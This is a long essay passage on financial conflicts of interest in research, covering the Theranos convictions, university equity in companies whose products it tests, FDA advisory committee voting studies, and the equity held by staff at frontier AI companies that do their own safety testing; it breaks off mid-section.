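The researchers didn't know the volunteers' true values, so they couldn't say which company was right on any one test. Some of the 15 differences may have been between Quest and LabCorp. Theranos's extra abnormal results in healthy people do suggest that it was less accurate. But most of the tests, such as cholesterol and blood counts, were ones Theranos ran on modified commercial machines, so the comparison shows little about the Edison.

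### Verdicts and appeals

In its *Complaint* (2018), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, accused Holmes and Theranos of selling shares fraudulently. Both settled. The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) reported that more than $700 million had been raised and that Holmes would give up majority voting control of Theranos.

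Federal prosecutors then brought criminal charges. Separate juries heard the two cases.

| Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Wire fraud, three investors from 2013 | No verdict | Guilty |
| Wire fraud, three investors from 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Acquitted | Guilty |
| Wire fraud, patients | Acquitted on three counts; prosecutors dropped a fourth | Guilty on four counts |
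| Prison sentence | 11 years 3 months | 12 years 11 months |

The jury that acquitted Holmes of defrauding patients had to decide whether she had intended to defraud them, not whether their test results were accurate. One patient testified that a Theranos HIV test came back positive and that two later tests were negative. Balwani oversaw the laboratory, and at his own trial prosecutors could link him to sending out inaccurate results.

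The judge also ordered the two to repay $452 million. The appeals court upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment in February 2025. ABC7 News' *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition* reported that the court then refused to rehear Holmes's appeal, so she could appeal only to the Supreme Court. The *Appendix* (2026) to Balwani's Supreme Court petition records that the appeals court denied his request for a rehearing in December 2025. According to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*, the Supreme Court has since declined to take his case.

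Holmes has also asked President Trump to shorten her sentence, ABC News reported in January in *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). She was still serving it in September, when *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026) gave August 2027 as the date of her move to a halfway house.

### Fraud or sincere belief?

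Fraud is deliberate deception, whereas a biased investigator believes the result she reports. Some of what happened in the laboratory could have come from sincere belief. A founder who is sure that her device works will tend to see a strange reading as a glitch and a failed check as a technician's mistake. Holmes was still blaming the laboratory in 2016, when she had much less to gain by it. The staged demonstrations and the borrowed logos are much harder to explain this way, because they gave people a false impression of who or what had done the testing.

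The verdicts don't settle what Holmes believed about the Edison. Prosecutors also presented evidence that she misled investors about revenue, military work and the Walgreens partnership, and Nguyen noted that prosecutors could prove those claims false without Das's testimony about the device. Holmes may have believed in the Edison and lied about the finances. She may also have been sincere at first and become less so, since admitting a fault gets harder once investors have bought shares and patients have acted on their results.

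The case therefore reveals little about how often equity biases honest investigators, especially since Theranos is famous because it was extreme. It does show the limits of disclosure, which the federal rules for investigators mainly rely on. Investors knew they were dealing with the founder of a private company, and knowing exactly how many shares she held wouldn't have revealed that the Edison was failing its checks.

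Independent testing would have helped more, but only if Theranos hadn't controlled it. Pandori described proficiency testing as "a neutral way" to judge a test's quality, but it stopped being neutral once the company chose which machine to use. Outsiders who had doubts also had little reason to publicise them. Pfizer stopped doing business with Theranos, and Holmes went on using Pfizer's logo.

The inspection succeeded partly because CMS could demand records that Theranos had kept from investors and patients. Inspectors also didn't need to know whether Holmes was lying or deluding herself to see that 29% of a month's quality checks had failed.

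## What changes when the university holds the shares?

A university or hospital may own equity in a company whose product its own doctors are testing. If the investigator owns no shares, the rules on personal holdings don't apply, even though the people supervising the trial are employed by a shareholder. These institutional stakes are common in the United States. No federal rule appears to require universities to disclose or manage them, and nobody seems to have tested whether they affect trial results.

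### How universities come to own companies

In 1980 Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which lets universities own the inventions their researchers make with federal money and license them to companies. Start-ups rarely have much cash, so they often pay for a licence partly in shares. TechNewsLit reported on a survey of American research institutions that counted 1,024 new companies in 2016, nearly 500 of which had given the institution equity in return for a licence.

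In Britain, a university negotiates its share of a new company, or spinout, with the founders. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Average university equity stakes in spinouts fall sharply amid competition for investors* puts the average university stake at 16% in 2024, down from 22% in 2023. The Academy's *Spotlight on Spinouts* (2026) calls 16% a historic low and attributes it to 2023 guides to investment terms. For software companies, the average is still about 17%, although government guidance recommends 10% or less, according to the Academy's *Overview of deep tech spin out report* (2026).

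A university's stake shrinks when the company sells new shares to investors. If the stake starts at 20% and investors then buy a quarter of the company, it falls to 15%. Dealroom, the data company behind the Academy's figures, found that about 30% of spinouts had raised outside money before their shareholdings became public. Universities had therefore taken more at the start than the older averages suggested.

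Universities and hospitals also buy shares with their own money, directly or through a venture fund, which invests in young companies and divides the profits among its backers.

The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Impact of the Bayh-Dole Act and Academic Technology Transfer* (2026) reports that American universities signed more than 10,277 licences and options in 2025 and helped launch over 1,050 start-ups. MIT's *FY2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) lists $60.9 million in revenue from licences and equity for the year. None of these figures measures how often universities test the products of companies they partly own. The closest figure comes from *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, a 2003 review by Bekelman, Li and Gross, which found that about two thirds of academic institutions held equity in start-ups that sponsored research at the same institution. That research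 didn't have to involve patients, and a university with one tiny holding counted the same as one with fifty.

### Who supervises a shareholder?

A university can order an investigator to sell her shares, or it can put someone else in charge of the trial. When the university itself owns the shares, the officials who would make those decisions work for the shareholder. The ethics board is often part of the university too, and federal rules require only one of its members to come from outside.

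If a university's shares in a company rise from $1 million to $10 million, the hospital doctor who rates a patient's eye redness as a 2 or a 3 may gain nothing. The university's stake should therefore bias individual measurements less than a founder's shares would. It is more likely to affect how closely a committee reviews a trial, what the consent form tells patients, or what happens to an employee who complains.

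The two kinds of stake often occur together, because the professor who invented the product and the university that owns the patent both get shares in the start-up. Penn held 3.2% of Genovo, and Wilson held 30%. *Enhanced Cancer Therapy Using an Engineered Designer Cytokine* discloses a similar arrangement at Virginia Commonwealth University. One author co-founded the company that funded the research, he and the university both held equity in it, and the university managed the research agreement.

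### Boston University buys a drug company

In 1987 Boston University (BU) went much further than taking shares for a licence and bought a controlling interest in Seragen, a nearby company developing a drug that joined a toxin to an immune protein. The Harvard Crimson later reported that ten BU trustees had bought Seragen shares two months after the purchase. Together they held only 0.4% of the company, but their board was responsible for the university's investments.

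Seragen kept running short of money, and BU kept supporting it.

| Date | What BU committed |
|---|---|
| 1987 | About $25 million for 68.3% of Seragen |
| By 1990 | At least $10 million in loans |
| Mid-1990s | A guarantee for $11.8 million of bank loans |
| 1997 | $5 million for Seragen's manufacturing plant |

BioWorld reported that BU received the right to buy 1.39 million shares at $4.75 each in return for the guarantee. The market price was then $6.25, so the right was worth about $2.1 million if BU used it immediately and the price held.

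Seragen reported bad news while BU was its majority shareholder. It discontinued a placebo-controlled trial in psoriasis, even though patients in an earlier study had improved by 32% to 46% on average, according to BioWorld. Osborne reported that 37% of patients in a later trial withdrew because of adverse events. This counts somewhat in BU's favor, though a publicly traded company is legally required to tell investors about results this important.

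BU now owned much of Seragen, and with the plant it also took on part of the testing, administering the company's trials. The sale obliged BU to provide Seragen with clinical trial services for two years, according to a Delaware judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the company (Noble, 2006, *Oliver, et al. v. Boston University, et al*). BU Bridge's *BU launches Marathon Biopharmaceuticals* (1998) reported that about 100 Seragen employees moved to a new firm BU had set up for the work.

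In 1998 another drug company, Ligand, agreed to buy Seragen for about $75 million, and the sellers had to decide how to divide the money. Five of Seragen's six directors had a substantial stake in how it was divided, either personally or through BU, according to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Awards $4.8 Million, Plus Interest, to Minority Shareholders*. They raised the payment to BU for the plant from $5 million to $8 million, which left less for the ordinary shareholders. John Silber, BU's president, testified that there could be no conflict because the university and the other shareholders had "an identity of interests".

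The court disagreed, and in April 2006 it awarded the minority shareholders more than $4.8 million plus interest. Noble criticised BU for not using an independent committee or independent advisers. He accepted that BU had lost a lot of money on the plant, and that Seragen would probably have failed before the merger without the university's support. The FDA approved Seragen's drug in 1999 for a rare lymphoma, so the investment helped bring a treatment to patients.

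The judgment was about shareholders' money, not the trials. But Silber's reasoning would be just as tempting in research, since a university can easily believe that its patients, its scientists and its investments all benefit from the same result. Because BU stood on both sides of the deal, corporate law required it to prove that the deal was fair. A university that tests its own company's drug doesn't face an equivalent burden under the federal rules on research conflicts.

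### The Cleveland Clinic's heart device

The Cleveland Clinic, an Ohio medical centre known for heart surgery, acquired its stake through a venture fund. *Was Topol Fired for Investigating Conflicts of Interest at the Cleveland Clinic?* (2005), a doctor's post on the blog Health Care Renewal, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of the arrangement. The Clinic put $25 million into the fund, Foundation Medical Partners, and was entitled to 38% of its profits. Toby Cosgrove, who ran the Clinic's heart surgery department, was one of the fund's managing partners and invested about $200,000 that the fund lent him.

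In 2002 the fund invested $3 million in AtriCure. The company made a device that burns lines of scar tissue into the heart to block the signals that cause atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Cosgrove joined AtriCure's board and developed another device for the company, on which he would receive royalties. In 2004 he became the Clinic's chief executive.

The Clinic's own profit from AtriCure was likely to be modest for a hospital that could put $25 million into a single fund. According to AtriCure's *Amendment No. 5 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2005), the fund held 552,079 shares bought at $5.43 each, and the company expected to go public at $12 to $14. At $13, the fund would gain about $4.2 million, and the Clinic's 38% would be about $1.6 million.

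AtriCure probably benefited more from the Clinic's reputation. According to its prospectus, the company's strategy included research relationships with prominent doctors at places like the Clinic, and it believed their publications and talks had helped make the device a standard option. Nearly all of AtriCure's revenue came from use of its main device on the heart, a use that the FDA had not approved and that AtriCure was not allowed to promote. Clinic surgeons, including Cosgrove, published results for 513 patients. Their paper identified two authors as AtriCure consultants but left out Cosgrove's ties and the stock options that the company had offered to both consultants.

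The Clinic's internal oversight worked better than one might expect. In the winter of 2004–05 its conflict-of-interest committee learned that the fund had invested in AtriCure and two other companies with research at the Clinic. In February the ethics board told researchers to pause trials of all three companies' products. The pause ended in May, after the Clinic reworded its consent forms. The committee also began examining Cosgrove's roles, and he soon left AtriCure's board and said he would give up his position at the fund. Kensik (2006) reported that he later said he had received no money and had directed any future profits to the Clinic. Giving the Clinic those profits would have turned part of his personal stake into an institutional one.

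But the committee learned about the investment more than two years after the fund made it, and its members then had to investigate their own chief executive. In December 2005 one member, the cardiologist Eric Topol, lost his post as head of the Clinic's medical college, and with it his seat on the committee. Cosgrove called the change streamlining. *Ties to Industry Cloud a Clinic's Mission* (Abelson and Saul, 2005) reported that Topol thought a main reason was his criticism of the drug company Merck. His removal may not have been retaliation for the committee's work, but a committee can't be very independent if the person it is investigating can remove a member.

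MM&M's *Cleveland Clinic overhauls ethics, as Topol departs* reported that an internal review found "some shortcomings" in Cosgrove's disclosures. In May 2006 the Cleveland Clinic moved investment decisions from doctors and administrators to its trustees, according to KFF Health News' *Cleveland Clinic Board Revises Conflict-of-Interest Policies*. It also promised to tell the ethics board and trial participants more about researchers' financial interests. A new database, closed to the public, would track the interests of staff and trustees. In Ideastream Public Media's *New Clinic Conflict of Interest Policy* (2006), Adil Shamoo, a biochemist who edited a journal on research accountability, said patients' safety shouldn't depend on "an individual's goodwill".

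The FDA (2011) approved a version of the device for some patients with atrial fibrillation who were having open-heart surgery anyway. In the trial the agency had required, 76% of patients were free of atrial fibrillation after six months and 9.1% had major complications, according to CTSNet's *The ABLATE Trial*. AtriCure's prospectus had given a success rate of about 90% for early studies at the Clinic and Washington University. The later trial counted patients as free of atrial fibrillation only if they no longer took drugs for their heart rhythm, so the lower rate doesn't show that the early studies were biased.

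### Guidance, but apparently no federal rule

In 2008 the Association of American Medical Colleges and the Association of American Universities urged their members to adopt policies on institutional stakes within two years. They advised universities not to conduct research on people in which they have a significant financial interest in the result, unless there is a compelling reason. Their definition also covered senior officials' interests, which matters in a case like Cosgrove's.

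In 2009, the Institute of Medicine advised governing boards to set up committees on institutional conflicts of interest, with at least one outsider and nobody with a relevant conflict. It also asked the NIH to require universities to report institutional conflicts.

The revised rule that the government published in the Federal Register (2011) doesn't cover a university's own shares, and AAMC's *Implementing the Final Rule on Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2012) describes it as a regulation on individual conflicts. The FDA's rule also covers only investigators. No later federal rule appears to cover the university's shares, so whether anyone examines them depends on the university's policy. The Cleveland Clinic's *Conflicts of Interest in Business Affairs and in General*, for example, now requires the clinic's officials to disclose its financial interests in research.

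*Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, a literature review, found 48 relevant publications from 1998 to 2022, two thirds of them empirical. But no study appears to have compared trial results at institutions with and without a stake in the product. Bekelman's pooled odds ratio is about company funding, so it doesn't answer this question. A study that did would have to separate the effect of the university's shares from that of the inventor's, since the inventor often works there. It would also need records of university holdings, which journals seldom publish.

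### What university equity pays for

The best argument for letting universities own shares is that many inventions would otherwise go undeveloped. A large company may not want an untested treatment for a rare disease, while a start-up may want it but have no money for the licence. Shares let the university wait for payment until the product succeeds, and any profit can pay for more research. *Driving the Innovation Economy* (2026), from AUTM, the association of university technology transfer offices, reports that 69% of university licences go to start-ups and small companies, and that public-private partnerships have developed more than 200 drugs and vaccines since 1980.

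These figures are better evidence for licensing than for equity, and they don't show how many of the products would have reached patients anyway. But replacing shares with royalties wouldn't remove the conflict, because royalties also depend on the product's success. A fixed fee would remove it, but that is the kind of payment start-ups find hardest to make.

The Royal Academy of Engineering favors smaller university stakes partly because they leave more equity for academic founders. That may be good for the company, but if a founder also runs the trial, the smaller stake shifts equity from the university, which doesn't assess patients, to someone who might.

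Trustees are not necessarily neutral investors either. Kowalczyk, Ryley and Wen (2021), in *Some Dana-Farber Cancer Institute trustees stood to profit from their philanthropic role*, reported that the Boston cancer centre had long supported trustees who invested in and even ran its start-ups, until the newspaper asked about the practice. The Cleveland Clinic's decision to let trustees choose its investments protects research only if the trustees have no such interests.

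### Would moving the trial help?

The obvious remedy is to have another institution test the product. Its doctors and ethics board wouldn't work for a shareholder, and the original university could keep its shares. In a late-stage trial with dozens of hospitals, leaving one out makes very little difference, so there is seldom a good reason to include a hospital that has a large stake in the company.

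Early trials are harder to move to another institution. The inventor's team may be the only one that knows how to make the product or perform the operation, and sending patients to less experienced doctors could put them at greater risk. In McKinney and Korn's *Should an Institution That Has Commercial Rights in a New Drug* (2005), Ross McKinney argued for letting universities run such trials if an external review board approves them. An external board would have solved part of the problem at Penn, where the university held shares and ran the review board. But an external board also depends on what investigators tell it, and Wilson's reports to Penn's board were misleading, so it would need someone on site to check the patients' records.

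Moving a trial to another institution also leaves other financial ties in place. Surgeons who consulted for AtriCure took part in its early studies, and most of those patients were at Washington University, not the Clinic. The new institution may own shares itself. AtriCure's prospectus lists a Duke University venture fund among its shareholders, with 10,443 shares worth about $136,000 at the expected price. If the company still pays for the trial and controls the data, it can also decide not to publish a bad result.

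## Is concern about investigators' industry ties exaggerated?

Some doctors think rules on researchers' industry ties do more harm than the ties themselves. Their argument is reasonable for consultants, and studies of how experts vote partly support it. It is much weaker for an investigator who owns part of a company and also judges whether its product works.

Thomas Stossel, a Harvard blood specialist, wrote in *Overregulation of conflicts hinders medical progress* (2007) that doctors and companies have "a harmony, not a conflict, of interests". The American Council on Science and Health, a non-profit group, made a similar argument the next year in *Scrutinizing Industry-Funded Science*, by the journalist Ronald Bailey. In 2015 the New England Journal of Medicine, which in 1984 had been the first journal to make authors disclose their financial ties, ran three essays by Lisa Rosenbaum, a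 cardiologist and its national correspondent. Its editor, Jeffrey Drazen, wrote a supporting editorial. Three of the journal's former senior editors, Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell, called the series "seriously flawed and inflammatory" in *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (2015).

Stossel disclosed that he owned part of two companies. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know reports in its profile *American Council on Science and Health* that drug companies were among ACSH's donors and prospective donors. But Stossel wanted researchers judged by what they say and do rather than by their motives, and the sceptics' arguments deserve the same treatment.

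### Do ties mark the best experts?

Companies want advice from people who know the field, so a tie may be a sign of competence. Stossel and the physician David Shaywitz wrote that companies had built relationships with "many of the best and brightest academic scientists", in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conflicts of Interest in Science*. Rosenbaum said in IRB Advisor's interview *The doc who kicked the hornet's nest* that keeping such researchers off expert panels means losing "the people who know the most". If so, ties might be associated with favourable results partly because good researchers choose better products to work on.

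The FDA's advisory committees offer a partial test of whether industry ties bias judgment. These panels of outside experts review the evidence on a product and vote on questions such as whether the FDA should approve it. Everyone at a meeting considers the same product and data, so if members with ties vote differently, it can't be because they have backed a better product.

*Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), which the FDA commissioned, scored 124 committee members on their publications, years of experience and citations by other researchers. Members who needed a waiver because of a financial interest averaged 0.40 on the resulting index, compared with 0.31 for the rest.

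That partly supports the sceptics, but the size of the financial interest had almost no correlation with expertise. Not every tie means that a company wanted someone's advice, either. In another sample of FDA committees, investments made up 30% of the members' interests whose type was known, and anyone can buy shares.

### How members with ties vote

If ties are only a sign of expertise, experts with ties to the drug's maker should vote much like experts with ties to its competitors. If money sways votes, ties to the maker should be associated with more support for the drug, and ties to a competitor with less.

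*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and could analyse the votes at 76 of them. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011, and separated members whose only ties were to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. The table compares how likely members with and without ties were to vote for the drug.

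| Study | Member's ties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | To the maker | Risk ratio 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) |
| Lurie and colleagues | To a competitor | Risk ratio 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) |
| Lurie and colleagues | To either | Risk ratio 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) |
| Pham-Kanter | To the maker only | Odds ratio 1.49 (p = 0.03) |
| Pham-Kanter | To the maker and competitors | Odds ratio 1.16 (p = 0.48) |
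| Pham-Kanter | Seat on an advisory board, for the maker only | Odds ratio 4.97 (p = 0.005) |

In the 2006 results, members with ties to a competitor were more likely to back the drug, which is hard to explain if money simply buys votes. The figure for ties to the maker comes from only 11 meetings, and the true ratio could easily be the same as the ratio for competitor ties. Lurie and colleagues suggested that having any tie may indicate a generally favourable attitude to industry.

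The FDA took the same figures as a sign that members tend to vote against their own financial interests. It then paid for a larger analysis that ran to early 2008 and included medical devices. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) found no evidence that a financial interest increases votes in favour of that interest. But the FDA's interpretation counts an expert who consults for a competitor as voting against self-interest even if they vote for a drug simply because they like new drugs, which reveals little about an expert who works for the maker.

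Pham-Kanter's results look worse for the sceptics. Members who work with several companies are probably the experts most in demand, yet they voted much like members with no ties, while those with ties only to the maker were more favourable. Expertise doesn't easily explain this pattern, but financial interests might, because interests in competing companies could partly cancel out. Still, the gap between members with ties only to the maker (1.49) and those with ties to several companies (1.16) could well be due to chance, since the published p-values imply a p-value of about 0.4 for the difference.

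The result for advisory boards is stronger, though the p-value implies a wide confidence interval, from about 1.6 to 15. The result also doesn't prove that the payments changed anyone's vote, because a company is likely to invite people who already think well of its drug.

None of this is good evidence about large shareholdings. In AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*, Kanter (the same researcher) said that a seat on the sponsor's advisory committee or an "ownership stake" raised support from 50% to 85%. An odds ratio of 4.97 would raise it from 50% to 83%, so she may have been describing mainly the advisory boards. During the period Lurie and colleagues studied, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, so a founder would never have voted on her own product.

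### Did the votes change any decisions?

Lurie and colleagues found that removing every member with a tie would not have reversed the outcome at any of the 76 meetings. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that a later paper also found that ties had little practical effect on committees' decisions.

The 2006 study did not cover a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, where the results were different. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

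In Public Citizen's *Presentation to the IOM Committee on Conflict of Interest in Medical Research*, Lurie, who worked for the consumer group, stressed another finding, that removing members with ties would have made the vote less favourable at 72% of the meetings that had such members. The figure sounds worse than it is because the calculation used the margin in votes. If a committee backs a drug by 12 to 0 and three members with ties leave, the margin falls from 12 to 9, even though those three voted like everyone else. In testimony published by another consumer group, CSPI (2024), Lurie recalled that the 2006 study had found only a "small" relationship.

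### How many experts have no ties?

In a 2007 study, Ackerley and colleagues also looked for replacements for 17 members with waivers. They found 70 people whose expertise scores at least matched the average for members with waivers, but concluded that many of them would need waivers too. They called the prospect of a conflict-free committee speculative and warned of higher costs and delays.

Six public interest groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) reported their argument that 30 of the 70 candidates had declared no conflicts, and that finding all 70 had taken only 88 hours of staff time. Thirty candidates for 17 places is a modest surplus, and it could be smaller in practice, since nobody had asked whether they were willing to serve and some may have had undeclared ties. Some committees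 already managed with few conflicts. At 7 of the 16 that Lurie and colleagues examined, no more than 20% of appearances by members and voting consultants involved a conflict.

Steinbrook and colleagues had faced the same problem as editors, when their journal barred authors with relevant financial interests from writing editorials and reviews. They found it "sometimes difficult, but nearly always possible" to recruit outstanding authors. Trial investigators without ties to the drug's maker are not especially scarce either. Ahn and colleagues searched hard for such ties and found none for 166 of 397 investigators, or 42%.

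The sceptics are right that excluding experts with conflicts of interest can cause problems. No cardiologist took part in an FDA meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* reported a 2024 survey in which committee members favoured allowing experts with conflicts, though a firm that prepares companies for these meetings ran the survey. A committee that excludes its only heart specialist needs to find another, which may be hard in a narrow field.

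### What do the rules cost patients?

Stossel recalled that when he trained, nearly 40 years earlier, heart attack patients languished on the ward for a month. He credited the improvement since then to companies working with entrepreneurial doctors and scientists. He also wrote that Harvard's limits on researchers' ownership of their inventions had stopped companies from licensing its technologies, and that a ban on consulting by the NIH's own scientists had left companies short of expert advice. Rosenbaum said she had turned down a consulting offer because she would have lost credibility as a writer.

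Health Care Renewal's *Say It Ain't So* (2015), a hostile review of Lisa Rosenbaum's series, objected that she and Jeffrey Drazen demanded rigorous proof that industry ties do harm but relied on anecdotes to show that conflict-of-interest rules do. The objection is fair, because nobody in this debate has measured how many treatments the rules delayed, and Thomas Stossel's examples don't include a drug that patients went without.

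The critics also don't oppose all collaboration. Steinbrook and colleagues accept research funding and genuine consulting on specific projects, but they argue that doctors who develop a product and hold patents or receive royalties should not evaluate it. Drazen's own example, the antibiotic streptomycin, meets that standard. Selman Waksman, a microbiologist, worked with the drug company Merck to develop it, but other researchers tested it on patients.

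Rosenbaum's better example was the 2013 American cholesterol guidelines, which recommended considering statins for many more people. Policy & Medicine's *Reconnecting the Dots* (2015) recounts that critics complained the drug industry would benefit most, and that 7 of the 15 committee members had current or past ties to it. Yet most statins were available as cheap generics, and two of the critics relied on an article that had exaggerated the drugs' side effects and needed a correction. Rosenbaum worried that such accusations would put patients off useful medicine.

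People were clearly more suspicious of the guidelines than the facts justified. But members with current industry ties couldn't vote on the recommendations, and an outside contractor chose the studies. Rosenbaum's defence of the guidelines therefore depends partly on the kind of restriction that critics of industry want.

An experiment described by The New Republic also supports her. Doctors read reports of invented drug trials that were identical except for the stated funding, and rated the trials as less rigorous when industry was named as the funder. Cochrane found that company-funded trials were generally at least as well conducted as others, though doctors do have good reason to wonder whether a company has left other trials unpublished.

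### Is there enough proof of harm?

Stossel wrote that allegations of harm rested on "conjecture and very few anecdotes". He complained that nobody had shown worse outcomes where commercial influence was present, or more misconduct at universities with lenient rules than at those with strict ones.

Marcia Angell, one of the three former editors, thinks this requires the wrong kind of proof. Her example in *We don't know whether conflicts of interest influence researchers* (2016) is a researcher who compares drugs A and B while holding a large equity interest in A's maker. The researcher may be scrupulously honest, but readers usually can't tell whether the shares have influenced the work. A judge with shares in one of the companies would not hear a dispute between them.

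The comparison with judges fits late-stage trials better than early ones, where it may be hard to find anyone to replace the inventor.

Stossel was wrong in 2007 to treat the problem as a few anecdotes, since Bekelman, Li and Gross had linked company funding to favourable conclusions four years earlier. He had a stronger case about investigators' own holdings, because Angell's evidence of distortion is also about company-sponsored trials, mainly the unpublished antidepressant studies, and the review of 550 cardiovascular articles found no association with authors' ties. No one seems yet to have compared trial results at universities with strict and lenient rules on equity. But if an investigator's shareholding biased a trial and made a drug look slightly better than it was, no patient could trace the harm to the shares, so a lack of documented victims is only mildly reassuring.

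### Ambition and ideology

ACSH's press release on its report, ACSH (2008), listed other things that can bias scientists, from political convictions to "the desire for glory in a given field". Rosenbaum (2015), in *Understanding Bias*, pointed out that nobody can randomly assign doctors to care about tenure, ideology or future stock returns, so separating the effects of these motives is nearly impossible. She also thinks hostility to industry is itself a bias. She told IRB Advisor that in a survey of ethics board members, bias against industry had been more common than bias in its favour.

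The desire for publications and promotion probably does affect research, but most researchers have it whether or not they own shares. A motive that is equally strong in investigators with and without shares can't explain why one group reports more favourable results. Ambition also doesn't always favour the product, since a researcher can become famous by showing that a popular drug doesn't work. An investigator who owns part of the company, however, normally gains only if the product does well.

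Investigators can sell their shares, but they can't discard their opinions the same way, and excluding everyone with opinions would leave nobody to do the research. Strong beliefs need other safeguards, such as blinding, a fixed protocol and reviewers who disagree with one another. The National Academies' chapter on FDA committees, *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, treats "intellectual bias" as a separate concern from financial conflicts.

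An inventor who sold their shares would still believe in the product, so the argument from ambition supports a stricter rule than a ban on equity, which is that someone else should test it. Rosenbaum agreed with a researcher she had interviewed that scientists who develop new treatments shouldn't test them in humans, because wanting a treatment to succeed can cloud their judgement whatever their finances.

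### Advising on a trial and judging its results

Rosenbaum would make exceptions for very rare diseases, where a single doctor may treat every patient, and for devices whose designer must demonstrate in person how to implant them. The argument that inventors know most is strongest in these cases, because someone who has spent ten years on a product may recognise a warning sign that nobody else would notice.

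That knowledge protects patients only if it reaches them and the people supervising the trial. In the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died, the researchers knew about the sick monkeys but did not mention them on the consent form. An inventor can also share such knowledge without running the trial. Vikas Saini, who heads a health care think tank, told the Canadian journal CMAJ that he accepts companies and doctors collaborating on an idea or a pilot study, but considers it very different for a company to help design the trial on which its profits depend.

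| Task | What the inventor can add | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of known dangers | Knowledge that others may lack | The inventor reports them; the ethics board and safety monitors act |
| Performing a new procedure | Skill, until others have learned it | The inventor operates; others measure the results |
| Choosing the comparator and main outcome | Advice on what effect to expect | Investigators without a stake |
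| Selecting patients | Advice on who would be at risk | Doctors without a stake, using written criteria |
| Judging outcomes and adverse events | Possible explanations for a reaction | Assessors who don't know who received the product |
| Analysing and publishing the data | Answers to technical questions | Statisticians and authors without a stake |

The FDA has used a similar division on its advisory committees, giving some members limited waivers that let them join the discussion but not vote. Those members could still sway the ones who voted. Lurie and colleagues looked for such influence and found no relationship between the share of members with conflicts of interest and how the whole committee voted, though their sample was too small to rule one out.

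The argument about expertise mostly fails for equity. A consultant may have ties because several companies wanted her advice, but a founder's fortune depends on one company. The founder therefore resembles the members with ties only to the maker, with far more money at stake. An inventor's special knowledge can still justify a large role in an early trial of a difficult procedure or a very rare disease. The sceptics are also right that nobody has shown that banning equity makes trials more accurate.

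The warning about losing experts applies to founders who can't sell their shares, since shares in a private company may have no buyers. It hardly applies to a doctor who bought stock in a listed drug company, because she can sell it before the trial starts and still contribute her expertise.

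## Who tests frontier AI models, and what do they stand to gain?

The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, do most of the safety testing before release. Many of their employees own company shares worth millions of dollars. Government institutes and non-profit groups also test some models, usually with the company's agreement. In the few cases that allow a comparison, insiders were not clearly more lenient than outsiders, and Anthropic once described its own model's behaviour more harshly than the outside testers did. There is more reason to be suspicious of how companies choose which scores to publish.

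### What the staff own

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported that employees held around 1.8 billion stock options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other units of equity. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, these were worth over $270 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so the average was about $50 million per employee, though former employees may hold some of the equity and early employees have far more than recent ones. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 had more than $100 million. Each of the seven founders was worth over $20 billion.

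Options can make their holders more willing to take risks, but options with an exercise price of $2.91 hardly have this effect when the shares trade near $97. If the share price falls by 10%, an employee with $10 million of these options loses about $1.03 million, compared with $1 million for someone holding the same value of ordinary shares. A single tester can seldom move the price that much, but a safety finding that delays an important model might.

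Cameron valued the company at $1.27 trillion at the close. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gave a higher figure earlier that day. Since the shares closed well above their $83 offer price, the lower valuation presumably leaves out some shares that the higher one counts. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, so most of their wealth still depended on the company.

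OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a public listing in 2026. Its staff have been able to sell shares in deals the company arranged. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), lists sales of $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026. The August deal valued OpenAI at $852 billion. By November the company was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, so employees who had sold in August missed a rise of almost half.

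Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's employees sold less stock than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had wanted to buy, perhaps because they expected a better price after the listing. Selling before an evaluation would reduce a tester's conflict of interest, but it can be expensive when the company is growing this fast.

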